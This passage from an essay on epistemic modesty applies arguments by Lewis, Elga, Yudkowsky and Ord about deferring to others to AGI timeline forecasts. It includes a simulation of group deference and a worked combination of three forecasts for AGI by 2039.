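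He also compares people to crude thermometers. The average of 100 readings has a tenth of the typical error of a single reading, but only if their errors are independent, and forecasters' errors rarely are. If everyone's errors are equally correlated, the correlation gives you no reason to put extra weight on your own opinion, but it does make agreement with the crowd a much weaker reason for confidence. Elga likewise says that the judgement of 99 peers should far outweigh your own if they assessed the question independently.

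Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who accepts equal weighting should lose confidence in it, because many philosophers reject it. Lewis makes an exception for modesty itself and admits that this is inelegant.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, mainly because he thought it makes people ignore evidence about how well they reason. If a third of all the people who believe they are awake are dreaming, a strictly modest person should be only 67% sure of being awake, even while reading small print that stays the same on a second look. Likewise, a careful person can still count having learned statistics as evidence of reasoning well, even though cranks also believe that their methods are better than other people's.

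Yudkowsky also asks why people who favour epistemic modesty don't defer to the majority of humanity about God. One of them replied "just no", and he thinks anyone who is allowed to answer that way is already relying on their own judgement. Lewis has a better answer. He gives theism a 10% chance, largely discounting its popularity because people don't come to believe in God independently of one another. This is the right kind of reason, but estimating how dependent people's beliefs are takes much of the judgement that modesty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lewis concedes that such corrections bring him close to arguing about the question itself.

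Yudkowsky does defer to particular people who have earned it. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs while his colleague Anna Salamon urged him to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. He points out that anyone comparing their public records at the time would have sided with him.

Yudkowsky and Lewis both appeal to results that nobody has properly counted. Yudkowsky hasn't seen modest people outperform others, while Lewis thinks that the contrarians people admire beat chance but are still wrong more often than right. Tournaments offer Lewis some support, since combined forecasts regularly beat nearly all the individual forecasters. In 2022, though, a modest person would have adopted the combined forecasts of AI test scores, which were far too low.

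A more precise argument appears in an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it is on. Knowing only that it is night, you should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and the hour makes no difference. Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works in the same way. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and these persuade experts, so

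P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

A geologist's claim about rocks is much stronger evidence than a teenager's, but if both give the same complete technical argument and the listener can follow it, knowing that one of them is a geologist adds very little.

An expert's authority still adds something, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because experts are more likely to know of evidence on the other side and because some steps in an argument take decades of experience to judge. The first commenter on his essay objected that experts hardly ever give their full case and often publish only a small part of what persuaded them. Yudkowsky agreed, though he thought people generally trust authority too much. He also named global warming as a subject with so many relevant observations that someone checking the evidence alone would do worse than someone choosing whom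 to trust.

In AGI forecasting, the value of an expert's opinion depends on whether readers can settle the question by examining the evidence themselves. A reader who has examined METR's data learns almost nothing from hearing that a famous researcher finds the trend impressive. But nobody can derive how long the trend will continue, and a reader who finds one answer persuasive may be missing an objection that would be obvious to an experienced researcher, so the researcher's opinion on that question is still evidence.

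### If everyone deferred

Lewis worries that modesty could be "parasitic on a community level", because people who only weigh other people's opinions discover nothing. He compares them to investors in index funds, who rely on somebody else to work out what shares are worth.

Suppose 100 people estimate a date in turn, each with independent and equally good evidence. Each person publishes a mix of their own estimate and the average of all the estimates published so far.

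| Weight each person gives the crowd | First person's share of the final average | Independent people the final average is worth | Typical error of the hundredth person, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 50% | 11% | 42 | 51% |
| 80% | 43% | 5 | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Increasing the weight people give to others' forecasts from 50% to 80% makes the hundredth person a little more accurate but removes most of the information from the group's average. A commenter on Lewis's essay reported similar results from an unpublished simulation of a crowd guessing how much a cow weighs, in which individuals did best with about 78% deference. People who aim for their own accuracy will therefore defer more than is good for the group.

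The group can avoid most of this loss if its members publish their independent impressions next to their final views, as Lewis recommends. It is less clear who would do the work of forming those impressions. Building a model of AGI timelines takes months, and a modest researcher has to start out believing the result will probably be less accurate than the existing consensus. Lewis suspects that people who make discoveries may need to be overconfident.

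Yudkowsky advises spending most of one's time on the question itself, which produces plenty of new evidence. But as the first row of the table shows, when people never defer, each person's forecast is about twice as far off as it needs to be. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a researcher can argue for a date in public and still use the average for personal plans.

### Broad timelines

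The philosopher Toby Ord applies a form of modesty to AI in *Broad timelines*. Well-informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for years, so he thinks nobody should be confident of a narrow range. To justify one, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of your peers sees the matter more clearly than you do, even though one of them does half of the time.

Ord adds that the individual forecasts are already broader than people assume. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, and his most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of AGI by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his forecast runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He suggests that a reasonable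 approach for a reader is to mix the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects a later date.

A commenter agreed with most of this but doubted that deferring to other experts should change a forecast of short timelines much. The commenter puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Taking other experts into account widens this forecast a bit and moves its median a bit later, but also raises the chance of a very early date, since some of those experts expect automation even sooner.

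How far the median moves depends on the weight given to other people's forecasts. Suppose they put the chance within five years at 25% on average. If the commenter gives them 30% of the weight, the commenter's 50% falls to about 43%. If the commenter counts as one voice among ten peers, as Lewis would have it, it falls to 27.5%. So the reply makes sense for someone who has reasons to trust their own judgement more than most experts', but, as Elga's race-goers illustrate, the disagreement itself can't be one of those reasons.

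Ord's argument is stronger as advice about planning than about forecasting. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of AGI during the present US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the following one and 24% later. A plan that suits only the most likely term would therefore fail nearly two times in three. But forecasters who give a broad range of dates still have to assign a probability to each one, and Kokotajlo's and Ord's medians are eight years apart.

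### A worked forecast: AGI by the end of 2039

Three sources give very different probabilities for this date, and each defines AGI in its own way.

| Source | Chance by the end of 2039 | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's formula | 3.4% | Software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | About 20% | A product that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour |
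| Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The base rate uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, 70 years without success and the 13 years from 2027 to 2039. This gives 13/(299 + 70 + 13), or about 3.4%. Counting research effort instead of years would give about 6%.

The panel's figure is approximate because it is the product of two median estimates: an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039.

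Kokotajlo's forecast is based partly on the AI Futures Project's model and partly on his judgement. It reaches 76% by January 2037 and 90% after 2050, so the date for 80% is an interpolation between those points.

The panel's event could come later than Kokotajlo's because somebody has to sell the system and most panelists have to recognise it as AGI. It could also come earlier, because the panel's standard is the 90th percentile, while Kokotajlo requires AI to match top experts. These differences might account for a gap of a few years, but probably not for a fourfold gap in probability.

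The next table combines the three numbers as if they described the same event. The weights and the assumed panel size of 100 are illustrative.

| Assumption | Base rate | Panel | Kokotajlo | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person counts once | 1% | 98% | 1% | 20% |
| The panel counts as 3.3 independent experts | 19% | 62% | 19% | 28% |
| Every source counts once | 33% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
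| The panel has already used the base rate | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The panel has already used Kokotajlo's evidence | 50% | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| The panel has already used both | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

Counting sources instead of people raises the answer from 20% to 34%. The assumptions about overlap matter more, since changing them can put the answer anywhere from 12% to 50%. These assumptions follow the rule for Nora and Karl, which gives a source no weight if someone else has already made full use of it.

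The panel's forecasts probably already reflect some of this evidence. Its members must know about METR's time horizons, since the institute asked them to forecast these, but they seem to have given the trend too little weight. Their forecast for the end of 2026 was so low that a model had nearly reached it before the survey closed. Few of them are likely to have worked through Davidson's formula, though many will have had a general sense that ambitious technologies take a long time.

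A forecaster can allow for partial overlap by giving the panel half the weight and the other two sources a quarter each. Averaging the probabilities then gives 31%, and averaging the log-odds gives 23%. The forecaster has little reason to prefer either figure, so a range of 20% to 35% is more honest. More elaborate weights would probably not help, judging by Clemen's review of past research.

The choice of model also has a large effect. Cotra's 2020 forecast for transformative AI implies a roughly 25% chance by the end of 2039. If it replaces Kokotajlo's and each source counts once, the combined chance falls from 34% to 16%. Her forecast is outdated, but anyone free to pick a single model can change the result more through that choice than by weighting sources equally instead of people.

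A panel's organisers could remove some of this uncertainty with little extra work by asking each member what chance they would have given AGI before considering any recent progress. A forecaster could then see whether the members' forecasts already included a base rate, and roughly how large it was.
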